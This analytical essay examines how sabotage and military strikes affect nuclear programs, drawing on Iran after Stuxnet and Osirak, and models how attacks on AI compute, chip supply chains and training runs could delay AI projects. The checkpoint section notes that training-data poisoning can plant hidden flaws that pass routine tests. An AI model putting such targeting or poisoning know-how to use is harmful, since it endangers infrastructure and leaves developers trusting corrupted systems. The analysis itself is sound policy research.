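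Sanctions can take years to work. Lonergan and Poznansky write that sanctions seem to have helped persuade Iran to sign the 2015 nuclear agreement, but only after many countries had joined in. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the owners stop once k passes 40, growing sanctions raise k from 10 by one unit a month. k would reach 40 after 30 months, but a program due to finish in 24 months would be complete before then, with k at only 34. Sabotage that delayed the program by eight months would give the sanctions enough time to work, but a four-month delay would not. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on what else is happening.

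More time does not always mean more pressure. Targets often find ways around sanctions, and a coalition may lose interest or break up. If k stayed at 20 instead of rising, no amount of delay would make the owners stop. The owners might also use the time to protect the program better, which would lower d.

When sabotage adds to the pressure from sanctions, the saboteur does not have to identify itself or make demands, because the governments imposing sanctions have already stated theirs. Deniability may even help, since an ally that would refuse to join a bombing campaign can support sanctions, and the target can negotiate without appearing to give in to an attack. But the target has to believe that an agreement will end the pressure. If it suspects that the governments offering to lift sanctions are also damaging its plants, it may reasonably wonder whether the sabotage will stop too.

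### The conflict between doubt and threat

An attacker can hardly use the same operation both to make the owners doubt themselves and to threaten them with more sabotage. The owners will doubt themselves only if they don't recognize the sabotage, while a threat usually requires that they know who did it. A state that claims the attack moves the owners to the bottom row of the table, where the distortion no longer has any effect.

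The attacker could try both in turn, staying hidden while doubts build up and then claiming the attacks. But the target would also learn from the claim that its engineers were better than they had seemed. In the example with sanctions of 30, it would correct its estimate from 24 percent back to 40, and carrying on would again be worth 10. The new threat would have to add more than 10 to k just to match the effect of the doubt it replaced. Telling only the target's leaders in private does not help, because they are the people whose confidence the sabotage was supposed to weaken.

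Separate operations avoid only part of the problem, because a state that claims one attack gives its targets a reason to suspect it whenever something else breaks. Vićić and colleagues note that governments therefore have an interest in hiding their ability to sabotage, which may conflict with their interest in showing it to deter others.

In the model, discovering the sabotage helps the program's owners because the attack only distorts the signal. But if saboteurs have also broken machines and can do so again, the owners may regain confidence in their engineers and still expect the program to fail. Known sabotage can therefore discourage them, but the attackers then have to keep getting through defenses that the owners have strong reason to improve.

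Hidden sabotage combines more easily with efforts to gain time. The attacker can stay silent while sanctions or diplomacy convey the demand, and the same broken machines can slow the program and make its owners doubt that it will work. If the owners later discover the cause, their doubt may disappear, but they do not recover the lost months.

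## What Iran decided after it was attacked

In theory, sabotage can change a government's mind by threatening more harm, by making its leaders doubt their program, or by gaining time for other pressure to work. Iran's leaders made several major decisions during the years of attacks, some to expand the nuclear program and others to limit it.

### What the dates can show

| Attack | A major decision that followed | Interval |
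|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet breaks about 1,000 centrifuges, around the end of 2009 | Iran offers to send low-enriched uranium abroad, May 2010 | About five months |
| Researchers discover Stuxnet, mid-2010 | Iran accepts a temporary freeze on parts of its program, November 2013 | More than three years |
| Assassins kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, 27 November 2020 | Parliament orders more enrichment and fewer inspections, early December 2020 | Less than a week |
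| Natanz loses power, 11 April 2021 | Iran announces enrichment to 60 percent, 13 April 2021 | Two days |
| Israel and the United States bomb the enrichment plants, June 2025 | Iran suspends cooperation with inspectors, late June 2025 | Days |
| Israel and the United States attack again, from 28 February 2026 | Iran agrees to dilute its enriched uranium, June 2026 | Less than four months |

Iran's quickest decisions after the attacks all expanded the program or restricted inspections, while its concessions took months or years. Provocation would explain this pattern, but so would the normal pace of diplomacy, because a government can announce defiance in a day, while an agreement needs a partner and usually long negotiations.

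An attack can't have caused a decision that came before it, but timing alone can't show that it caused a later one. Iran's offer of May 2010 came after Stuxnet had broken centrifuges, but the Cato Institute found no indication that this damage motivated Iran. Nobody had publicly identified the malware when Iran made the offer, and Iran had discussed a similar exchange in October 2009, before most of the machines broke.

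A decision made soon after an attack is more likely to be a response to it if the government rarely makes such decisions. Iran began to breach the 2015 nuclear agreement in steps in May 2019, a year after the United States left it. Iran had taken about seven major steps in 100 weeks by the time its Natanz enrichment plant lost power in April 2021. If it had taken them at random times, any given week would have had roughly a 7 percent chance of containing one. Iran moved to 60 percent enrichment two days after the power failure, so the timing was probably not a coincidence. But the dates don't show whether the attack changed the leaders' minds or gave them an occasion to do what they already wanted.

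### Expansion after Stuxnet

Iran's behavior after 2010 gives little support to the idea that Stuxnet frightened or discouraged its leaders. Its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing, and the number of working centrifuges grew after the interruption at Natanz. Iran also enriched uranium to higher levels than before the discovery of Stuxnet, as Physics Today noted in its summary of Ivanka Barzashka's argument. It had started enriching to 20 percent in February 2010, weeks after the centrifuges broke.

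If Stuxnet was a threat, Iran did not give in to it. According to the Cato Institute, Stuxnet motivated Iran to launch several waves of cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Iran had other reasons to attack these targets, including sanctions, but a government that retaliates has presumably decided whom to blame, so uncertainty about the culprit does not explain Iran's refusal. Such retaliation was unusual. In a Cato Institute analysis of cyber operations from 2000 to 2016, Valeriano and Jensen found that few compelled the enemy and even fewer led to a response in cyberspace.

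Whether Iran's leaders lost confidence is harder to test, since their private opinions of their engineers are unknown. They may well have had doubts in early 2010, when the machines were breaking for no apparent reason. But they did not abandon enrichment, and they would hardly have negotiated for years to keep it if they had lost faith in it. The 2015 agreement let Iran keep running 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, the model that Stuxnet had attacked. This is only weak evidence of confidence in the IR-1, because the other governments wanted Iran to use its least capable machines.

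Trita Parsi, then president of the National Iranian American Council, interviewed Iranian officials at length. In his account, which the Cato Institute cites, Iran expanded its program to show that pressure would fail unless the West also made concessions. The officials had an obvious interest in telling an American visitor this, but Iran's offers before and after the expansion are consistent with it.

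### The deals of 2013 and 2015

In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its program while it negotiated with the United States and five other powers. In July 2015 they reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited enrichment and extended inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Sabotage is one of four common explanations for why Iran agreed, along with the sanctions, a new Iranian president, and American willingness to accept some enrichment.

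Critics of sabotage point out that Iran had offered concessions long before Stuxnet. The Cato Institute recounts that in 2003 Iran sent the Bush administration a secret proposal through the Swiss embassy. Iran offered to accept intrusive inspections and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, if the United States ended its hostile policy. Iran then had 164 operating centrifuges, about one-thirtieth of the number it kept under the 2015 agreement. In May 2010, Turkey and Brazil helped negotiate an offer under which Iran would send low-enriched uranium to another country. The offer largely followed an earlier proposal by the Obama administration.

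American officials questioned how far Iran's leaders had approved the 2003 message, so it may overstate what they would have accepted. Iran also made that offer under pressure, since the United States had just invaded Iraq. In the same year, Iran halted its covert weapons program because of international pressure and the risk of military attack, according to Eric Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of how Iran tried to use its ability to build a bomb. The early offers are therefore good evidence that Iran could negotiate without first being sabotaged, but not that it would have negotiated without any threat.

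Sanctions are the most obvious explanation for the deals. Between 2010 and 2012 the United States and the European Union sharply restricted Iran's oil sales and banking, and Iran's main demand in return for limits on its program was relief from these measures. Yet Iran was installing centrifuges at the same time. This makes sense if Iran wanted relief but expected better terms with a larger program, since it could install machines cheaply and later give some of them up.

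Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator, won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to ease Iran's isolation. Iran agreed to the interim deal less than four months after he took office, so he probably made a difference. But American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman before his election, and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who had the final say, was in power throughout. Sanctions had also helped Rouhani win by making his message popular.

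The United States had also changed its position. For years it and the UN Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, but the interim deal was meant to lead to a permanent agreement that would allow a limited amount. This helps explain why the talks succeeded when earlier ones had failed. If Washington dropped the demand to suspend enrichment because Iran's program had grown too large to eliminate by negotiation, then Iran's expansion worked as the officials Parsi cites said they intended.

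Sanctions and American acceptance of enrichment together best explain the deals, because each side obtained something it had sought for years. Rouhani probably brought the agreement forward and made it easier to reach. Stuxnet was at most a minor direct cause. By November 2013 Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, twice as many as before the attack. If the damage had persuaded its leaders to stop, they would more likely have done so in 2010 or 2011, when the plant was weakest. The remaining argument for crediting sabotage is that without it there would have been no time to negotiate.

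### Did sabotage gain time for diplomacy?

The strongest argument for sabotage is that it kept Israel from bombing Iran until sanctions and talks could work, as President Obama reportedly hoped it would. In January 2011 Albright and Stricker wrote that Iran's setbacks would "reduce the imminence of military strikes", and that Meir Dagan's forecast of no Iranian bomb before 2015 had shifted the debate. Governments imposed the heaviest sanctions in 2012, the interim deal followed in 2013, and Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until 2025.

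On this argument, sabotage had to reassure Israel's leaders but did not have to impress Iran, so the delay those leaders believed in mattered more than the real one. The false sense of extra time that Barzashka criticized could therefore have been Stuxnet's main benefit, provided that other governments used the time.

There is fairly good public evidence that American officials hoped for this result, but much weaker evidence that they achieved it. Prime Minister Netanyahu disputed Dagan's forecast, so the delay had clearly not reassured him. In September 2012 he told the UN that the world should not let Iran accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for a bomb. Iran had produced that material at Fordow and in a smaller plant at Natanz, and Stuxnet is not known to have damaged either.

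American opposition is a strong rival explanation for Israel's restraint. Brewer considers it the main reason Israel spared the core of Iran's nuclear program when it attacked other targets in October 2024. Israel bombed the enrichment plants the following June, after a new administration in Washington dropped the objection. The Obama administration had also urged restraint, so Israel might have held back in 2010–2012 even without Stuxnet. Sabotage may still have helped, even if it wasn't decisive, because American officials could argue for patience more convincingly if they could point to broken centrifuges.

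Stuxnet delayed the growth of Iran's uranium stock by six months at most, a small part of the nearly four years between the damage and the interim deal. According to the Cato Institute, the stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, an average of about 125 kilograms a month. Six more months at that rate would have added about 750 kilograms, or 9 percent of what Iran had when it agreed to the freeze, so the negotiators would have faced much the same problem without Stuxnet.

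A few months could still have been decisive if Israel had been close to attacking or Iran close to building a bomb. Most analysts thought Iran had not decided to build one. Albright and Stricker expected inspectors to detect any diversion of uranium from Natanz within two months, long before Iran could enrich enough for a weapon, and thought the likely condemnation and possible air strikes would deter it from trying. Inspections and the open threat of force were thus already restraining Iran. It is more plausible that the delay prevented an Israeli attack, but this claim needs better evidence of how close Israel came to attacking and what changed its leaders' minds.

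### From the killing of Fakhrizadeh to 60 percent

The deniable attacks of 2020 and 2021 produced no known concession. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, more advanced centrifuges, and an end to the inspectors' additional access unless other governments lifted sanctions. Iran resumed 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and restricted inspections in February.

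The killing probably helped to pass the law, but legislators had already drafted the bill. Rouhani's government opposed it as harmful to diplomacy. The bill's deadlines were also a way to press Joe Biden, who had just won the American presidency, to lift sanctions early. The attack strengthened officials who already wanted to expand the program against those who preferred to wait for negotiations. Governments often contain such factions, and an attacker who treats the target as a single decision-maker may not foresee which faction an attack will help.

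The move to 60 percent has a clearer link to an attack. Rouhani publicly called it an answer to the saboteurs' malice, which is stronger evidence than the dates alone. But indirect talks with the United States had opened in Vienna a few days before the power failure, and a stock of 60 percent uranium would improve Iran's bargaining position, so Iran might have taken this step later anyway. The attack probably affected the timing, but this evidence does not establish that Iran would otherwise have stayed at 20 percent.

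### Open threats and open war

Open threats worked somewhat better, though mostly to deter Iran from going further. Early in 2024 the United States bombed 85 targets linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and allied militias in Iraq and Syria, after a militia killed three American soldiers. Western officials had also warned Iran in private about its growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Between January and March Iran diluted some of it, the first time it had reduced that stock. Brewer thinks the warnings and the military response may both have contributed, but the amount diluted was too small to affect breakout time.

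Iran's later decisions were more mixed. In April 2024 its officials began to threaten openly that Iran could build a bomb if Israel attacked. After heavier Israeli strikes that October, they made few such threats and put more effort into diplomacy. But in the meantime, Iranian scientists had quietly begun computer modeling and work on metals and explosives that could help them build a weapon. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly looking for a quicker way to make a crude bomb. The pressure made Iran more cautious in public, but Brewer concludes that the conflict led it closer to a weapon because its other defenses had failed.

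Still, Iran did not rush to build a nuclear weapon, although it could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium within weeks. Brewer attributes this partly to fear that Israel and the United States would detect the attempt and stop it. This deterrence by denial depended on the two countries' military superiority and excellent intelligence. Covert operations probably made the intelligence more credible. In July 2024, for example, Israel killed the political leader of Hamas with a bomb hidden in his bedroom in Tehran, which showed how deeply its agents had penetrated the country. Sabotage might similarly strengthen an open threat by showing that the attacker can find and reach its target, even if it wins no concession by itself.

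After the strikes of June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, reportedly by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News.

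Iran's explanation for keeping inspectors out closely matches the problem of reassurance in coercion. In a note to the board in November 2026, published by the state broadcaster's IRIB News (2026), Iran's mission in Vienna wrote that normal inspections could not resume until the military threats ended completely and permanently. It saw no firm guarantee that the inspectors' findings, which the United States would receive as a board member, would not be used to plan more attacks. The mission also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the program, which it said would make assassinations and sabotage easier.

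A government hiding uranium could make the same argument, and Iran had restricted inspections four years before the June 2025 strikes. But Iran told the IAEA that it was firmly committed to resuming full inspections when conditions allowed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the agency's board that Iran would consider inspection requests case by case and had not used what it claims is a right to suspend its obligations, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran. Other governments could test Iran's sincerity by offering credible guarantees against attack in exchange for access.

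Open war did bring one substantial concession. Under a memorandum of June 2026, Iran was to dilute its enriched uranium at a minimum, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). By then the war had killed Khamenei and other senior officials. Iran could also offer to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The memorandum is evidence that extreme force combined with benefits could obtain a promise from Iran, but it provides very little evidence about what deniable sabotage could do.

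The agreement soon broke down over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), and by late August President Trump had turned to economic pressure. In November, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the memorandum was no longer under discussion and that Iran would not let its enriched uranium leave the country. He asked what such a deal was worth when fighting had resumed 15 days after it, and demanded firm guarantees, according to *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ', Mỹ cảnh báo về vũ khí* on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. Iran also raised the possibility of enriching to 90 percent, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. On 1 December Qatar was still trying to revive the talks.

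### Iraq after Osirak

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 shows how one attack can both delay a program and strengthen the resolve to pursue it. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq was nevertheless close to a nuclear weapons capability ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

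Her argument depends on what Iraq was doing before the raid. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, her policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq did not intend Osirak to produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq wanted know-how from the reactor that it could use if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without international inspections. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her view that the program was drifting and had inconsistent political support. If she is right, Israel destroyed a fairly poor means of making a bomb and gave Iraq's leaders a reason to look for a better one.

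This evidence is stronger than a sequence of dates because Braut-Hegghammer could draw on material that became available after the American invasion of 2003. But Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam Hussein might have started a serious weapons program without the raid. Anyone who thinks he would have can reasonably count the harder technical route as a benefit of the raid. Either way, the raid failed as a warning to Iraq, even though Israel openly claimed it and made its demand clear.

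Braut-Hegghammer suspects that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, and foreign suppliers may refuse to help. A state that can already enrich uranium has expertise, sunk costs and influential officials who want to continue, so an attack could speed up its pursuit of a bomb. Syria may fit the early-stage pattern. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007 and did not acknowledge the strike until 2018, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. The unacknowledged attack may have ended the program, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway.

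In 2011 she named Iran as a state where an attack could have the opposite effect. Iran's research in 2024 and its move to 60 percent enrichment fit her warning, but no public evidence shows that it had built a bomb by late 2026. She also warned that bombing could drive a program underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. With inspectors shut out of the bombed sites, nobody outside Iran can rule out a hidden program.

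### How often cyber operations win concessions

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied a much larger set of cases in their 2018 book *Cyber Strategy*. Of 192 episodes of cyber operations between rival states, 11 (5.7 percent) led to an observable concession, according to Newsome's review of the book (2018). The successes came mostly from degradation, meaning costly and complex attacks, such as Stuxnet, that damage an adversary's networks or equipment. But degradation usually failed to produce political concessions, as did espionage and disruption, according to Valeriano's 2018 talk on the book.

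Newsome objects that the figure is misleading because most of the attackers were stealing secrets or spreading misinformation, not seeking a concession. If only a quarter of the 192 operations had sought a concession, for example, and all 11 successes were among them, the success rate would be 23 percent. He also disputes how the book classifies some cases. It counts the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as a failure because the outcome was not what North Korea intended, although the hackers got part of what they demanded.

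The count may also include concessions that cyber operations did not cause. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, whose abstract The IT Law Wiki reproduces, found that the rare concessions usually followed American operations. The United States often combines such operations with sanctions, diplomacy or military threats, any of which could have produced the concession, and the book describes cyber operations as an addition to traditional statecraft. Newsome's correction would raise the success rate, but removing concessions with other causes would lower it, so 5.7 percent is a poor estimate of the chance that a serious attempt at coercion will work.

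## How long attacks on AI compute could delay a project

Iran took 18 to 21 months to get the number of working centrifuges at Natanz back above its May 2009 level. At the current pace, the world's stock of AI chips quadruples in 18 months. This growth, which Iran's program never had, makes the damage from an attack on AI chips matter less every month, even if nobody repairs anything.

### Washout

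The effect of a one-time loss of compute shrinks as new compute arrives on schedule. This is called washout, and its speed depends on D, the number of months the stock of compute takes to double. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. The whole stock grows at the same rate as these additions once growth has been steady for a while. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 also reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling in slightly under nine months, so D is about nine.

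Growth used to be faster. An older Epoch AI estimate found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. If growth does slow, attacks will delay their victims longer.

Suppose that regrowth depends on the surviving stock, for instance because a company buys new chips with the income from its existing ones. After losing a fraction f of its compute, the company grows at the old percentage rate from a smaller base, and stays behind its old path by

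lag = D × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

A loss of 90 percent then costs about 3.3 D, or 30 months, and the company never catches up.

If new chips instead arrive on an unchanged schedule, the loss stays the same size while the stock grows around it. After n doublings the company is short by only f / 2ⁿ of the compute it had planned to have, and

lag = D × log₂(1 / (1 − f / 2ⁿ))

After two doublings, the same 90 percent loss has become a shortfall of 22.5 percent. The lag is about 0.37 D, or 3.3 months.

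| Months after a 90 percent loss | Shortfall | Lag behind the planned stock | Delay to a goal that needs the stock planned for that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 percent | 30 months | 8.3 months |
| 9 | 45 percent | 7.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 18 | 22.5 percent | 3.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 27 | 11 percent | 1.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 36 | 6 percent | 0.8 months | 0.7 months |

The last column is shorter than the lag because the damaged stock grows faster in percentage terms while it catches up. Destroying every chip instead of 90 percent of them would raise the lag after 18 months only from 3.3 months to 3.7, because three-quarters of the chips running by then would have been installed after the attack.

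The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. Chips that a company has already ordered would still arrive after an attack, but they need buildings with enough power and cooling. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that older data centers cannot run this equipment without being rebuilt, so a company that lost its buildings might receive chips it could not switch on. Investors and insurers might also hesitate to pay for a replacement that could be bombed too. But the leading developers have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which would make D six months. If new chips still came online on the original schedule, a developer growing that fast would be only about one month behind a year and a half after losing 90 percent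 of its compute.

### Better algorithms and slower research

Developers also find better algorithms, which let them train an equally capable model with less computing power. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An attack on chips leaves existing algorithms intact, so a project can recover its effective compute before it has replaced its hardware. In November 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. A calculation based on hardware alone would give a lead of two and a half years.

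But researchers need compute to test new ideas, so losing chips also slows the search for better algorithms. A calculation that adapts the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress estimates how much. It assumes that a company loses nine-tenths of its research compute for good and cuts experiments, automated researchers and training runs in proportion. Progress then becomes about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to eight times. In general, cutting compute by a factor of k slows progress by a factor of

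N = kˣ

and the median result corresponds to x ≈ 0.78. The exponent would be close to 1 if further improvements to algorithms were extremely hard to find, and lower if they were easy to find and researchers could manage well with less compute.

A company with one year of work left would therefore need about six years if it had to finish on a tenth of its compute. This five-year delay is far longer than the few months in the table because the calculation holds compute fixed after the cut, while in practice the slowdown fades once replacement chips arrive. The delay depends at least as much on how long an attacker can keep compute low as on how much compute it destroys at the start.

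### A model of open strikes

A quantitative model from 2026 combines algorithmic progress with washout to estimate how far military strikes could set back American and Chinese AI development. It has four steps:

1. It sets a target in effective compute, corresponding to a milestone such as a superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence.
2. It projects how much compute each country will have, using a forecast of global chip growth and Epoch AI's data on existing clusters. China's share of the world total starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips all become harder.
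3. It uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how quickly algorithms improve with the compute available.
4. It removes the compute that the strikes would destroy, runs the projection again and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

China's starting share is not far from other estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States.

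The model has three levels of attack. At the lowest level, minimal strikes, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. Hitting only the data centers has very little effect on the timeline, even though it destroys 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute at a few dozen sites. The country adds more compute each year than it did the year before, so new compute replaces most of what was lost.

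Strikes on the supply chain alone produce a peak delay nearly ten times as long as strikes on installed chips alone. If the number of chips doubles every nine months, about 94 percent of the chips that will exist in three years have not been made yet, so stopping production affects far more compute than destroying installed chips. Very few plants make and package the most advanced chips, and losing them would probably remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years.

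Attacks on chip factories work best early, when governments have the least evidence that a rival is close to anything dangerous. By the time powerful models provide that evidence, the rival already has most of the compute it needs in its data centers. The attacker may also depend on the same factories. If China attacked them, for example, it would lose access to many of the chips it imports or smuggles.

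Medium strikes hit both the chip supply chain and installed chips. They cause a peak delay not much longer than strikes on the supply chain alone, but they remain effective later in development, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones, which the strikes have also cut off.

In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing compute and the chip plants, then destroys 90 percent of whatever compute comes online each month. This is by far the most effective attack, but it is close to permanent war against the other country's industry and would make peace negotiations much harder.

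| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | Existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | Chip production | Peak delay nearly ten times longer, but little effect late in development |
| Medium | Both, once | Similar peak delay that lasts into later development |
| Maximal | Both, and most new compute every month | The longest delay |

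The model's results suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extensive attacks would delay a project by one to five years. One run simulated an attack that cut the leading company's present and future compute by 90 percent and also hit the supply chain. An early strike delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but a strike just before training would have finished delayed it by only six months. No attack in the last year of development caused a delay of more than three years in any scenario.

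### Pooling the compute that survives

A government under attack could give its leading AI project the chips that other companies were using. In the strike model, the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the country's surviving compute and of any compute added later. The company uses all of its compute for research and development and stops serving customers, which had taken 37 percent of its best compute at first and about 9 percent later on.

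Concentrating the country's surviving compute in the leading company nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. After some minimal strikes, the company ends up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. Suppose it had 15 percent of the country's compute, an attack destroys half of the country's total, and the company then receives nine-tenths of what remains. It would have 45 percent of the original total, three times what it had before.

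Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading developers did not use most of the world's AI compute, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares were growing, so a government would have plenty left to seize. But the model assumes the government takes over these chips in the same month as the strike, which seems optimistic. The chips may be of different types and in buildings with no fast connection between them, and their owners would have customers to serve and might fight the seizure in court. Pooling the chips would probably still offset a large part of the damage, but later and less completely than in the model.

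### Limits of the strike model

The model assumes that the attacked country keeps racing and pays whatever is needed to stay on its original building schedule. If it slows down because investors leave or its government becomes more cautious, the delay will be longer and partly the result of a decision. The model also assumes that AI systems will dramatically speed up AI research near the end. Without that acceleration, better algorithms would compensate for less of the lost hardware.

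Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence requires, or whether compute will be what limits a project. The strikes are also defined by the percentage of compute they destroy, which leaves out whether an attacker could hit the sites. Destroying one data center might take several strikes.

A subtler source of error is how forecasting models treat completed training. Cutting all past training compute tenfold along with the chips makes the estimated delay too long, because the company still has its best AI model and can keep improving it. The estimate is too short if each new algorithm multiplies the value of all past training, because a company has to run new training to benefit from a new algorithm. The AI Futures Project's original model has this second flaw. If the strike model inherited it, its estimated delays are somewhat too short.

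Even so, the results are a useful rough ceiling on how long deniable attacks on compute could delay a project, because a government that hopes to avoid blame can hardly destroy dozens of data centers and the world's most advanced chip plants. The ceiling does not cover stealing secrets, killing researchers or corrupting training data. A hidden saboteur might also be able to keep attacking compute for years, which in the model requires an open war.

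### How far a deniable attack could reach

Stuxnet probably broke only about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz, even though they were similar and all in one plant. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, expects malicious software to have more trouble with AI compute because several organizations may operate the compute and the hardware may differ from site to site. The operators could also notice the attack and stop it from spreading, if necessary by turning off the power.

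Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Permanently disabling all of them would put the world's AI compute 7.5 months behind where it would otherwise have been, if regrowth depended on the remaining compute. If new chips kept arriving on schedule, it would be 1.5 months behind after 18 months. A single project uses far fewer sites, so an attacker could reach a larger share of its compute, but the project could rent or borrow replacements.

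Suppose that deniable sabotage is about as effective as Stuxnet was against the working machines at Natanz, and disables a fifth of a project's compute for six months. If the project's total compute stayed constant, this would delay it by 1.2 months. But total compute grows by almost 60 percent in six months, so the project can make up the lost work in about three weeks.

Continuous sabotage causes somewhat longer delays. A project with a tenth of its compute always out of action stays about 1.4 months behind, and one with a fifth always out of action stays 2.9 months behind. These lags do not grow, however long the sabotage lasts, as long as the rest of the stock keeps growing. Sabotage also slows the search for better algorithms, which adds to the delay. By the formula for research with fixed compute, losing a tenth of compute slows progress by about 8 percent, or roughly one month in every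 year.

Abecassis saw a similar pattern in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a future crisis. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes stopped AI development. As he acknowledges, this is a small sample, and a game's results depend on what its designers and players believe about sabotage.

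An attacker who wants to deny responsibility might do better to delay new data centers than to damage existing ones. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of how states compete over AI, suggests that rivals could exploit weaknesses in supply chains or stir up existing local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects that serve them, but it gives no numerical estimate of the delay. If such a campaign kept delaying a tenth of new capacity by a year, the total stock of compute would be about 6 percent smaller than planned, a lag of less than a month. To set the stock back six months, the attacker would have to delay all new capacity by six months, which would be hard to do without being identified.

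### Restarting from a checkpoint

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Meta's technical report on Llama 3, a model it released in 2024, describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. The run stopped 466 times, and faulty hardware caused most of the 419 stops that were unexpected. The run still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so each stop lost less than 17 minutes on average. An attacker who could cause only ordinary crashes would need more than 2,500 of them to delay the developer by a month.

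Newer training runs use more chips and so have more parts that can fail, but this gives developers more reason to save checkpoints often and automate recovery. An attack that breaks chips is worse than a crash because the developer needs replacements before it can continue at full speed, but the developer still keeps the work it has saved.

Sabotage causes a longer delay if it quietly corrupts the model, because the latest checkpoints may then be corrupted too. The delay is the time since the last uncorrupted checkpoint, plus the time the engineers need to find the problem. If they notice after two weeks and search for another week, they lose three weeks. Abecassis expects developers to notice fairly soon because they track a model's performance closely during training.

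His argument works best for damage that makes the model visibly worse. According to Help Net Security, researchers have found that corrupting a model through its training data takes a nearly constant number of bad examples, however large the data set is. A model might behave normally in routine tests despite a hidden flaw. If the developer found the flaw only after training, it might have to repeat much of the run. The delay would then be weeks or months, since training runs take that long, though the second attempt might go faster on newer chips. An undiscovered flaw causes no delay and leaves the owners trusting a dangerous system, an outcome that someone worried about AI safety would want to avoid.

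Destroying every copy of a checkpoint would be much harder than damaging one data center, and the researchers would still remember what they had learned. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses how states might destroy a violator's compute to enforce an agreement to limit AI. It warns that the violator could smuggle out its model weights and algorithmic insights just before the attack, which would give it a large head start in rebuilding.

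### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran's drone attacks on data centers in 2026 provide a real test of how much delay such attacks cause, though the result is still unclear. On 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone came down nearby. According to Fortune (2026), AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

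Cloud companies divide each region into zones, groups of data centers that back one another up in case of a fire or power failure. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because the attack took out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Bahrain lost a second zone in April after more strikes. Tom's Hardware reported that AWS still expected repairs to take several months then.

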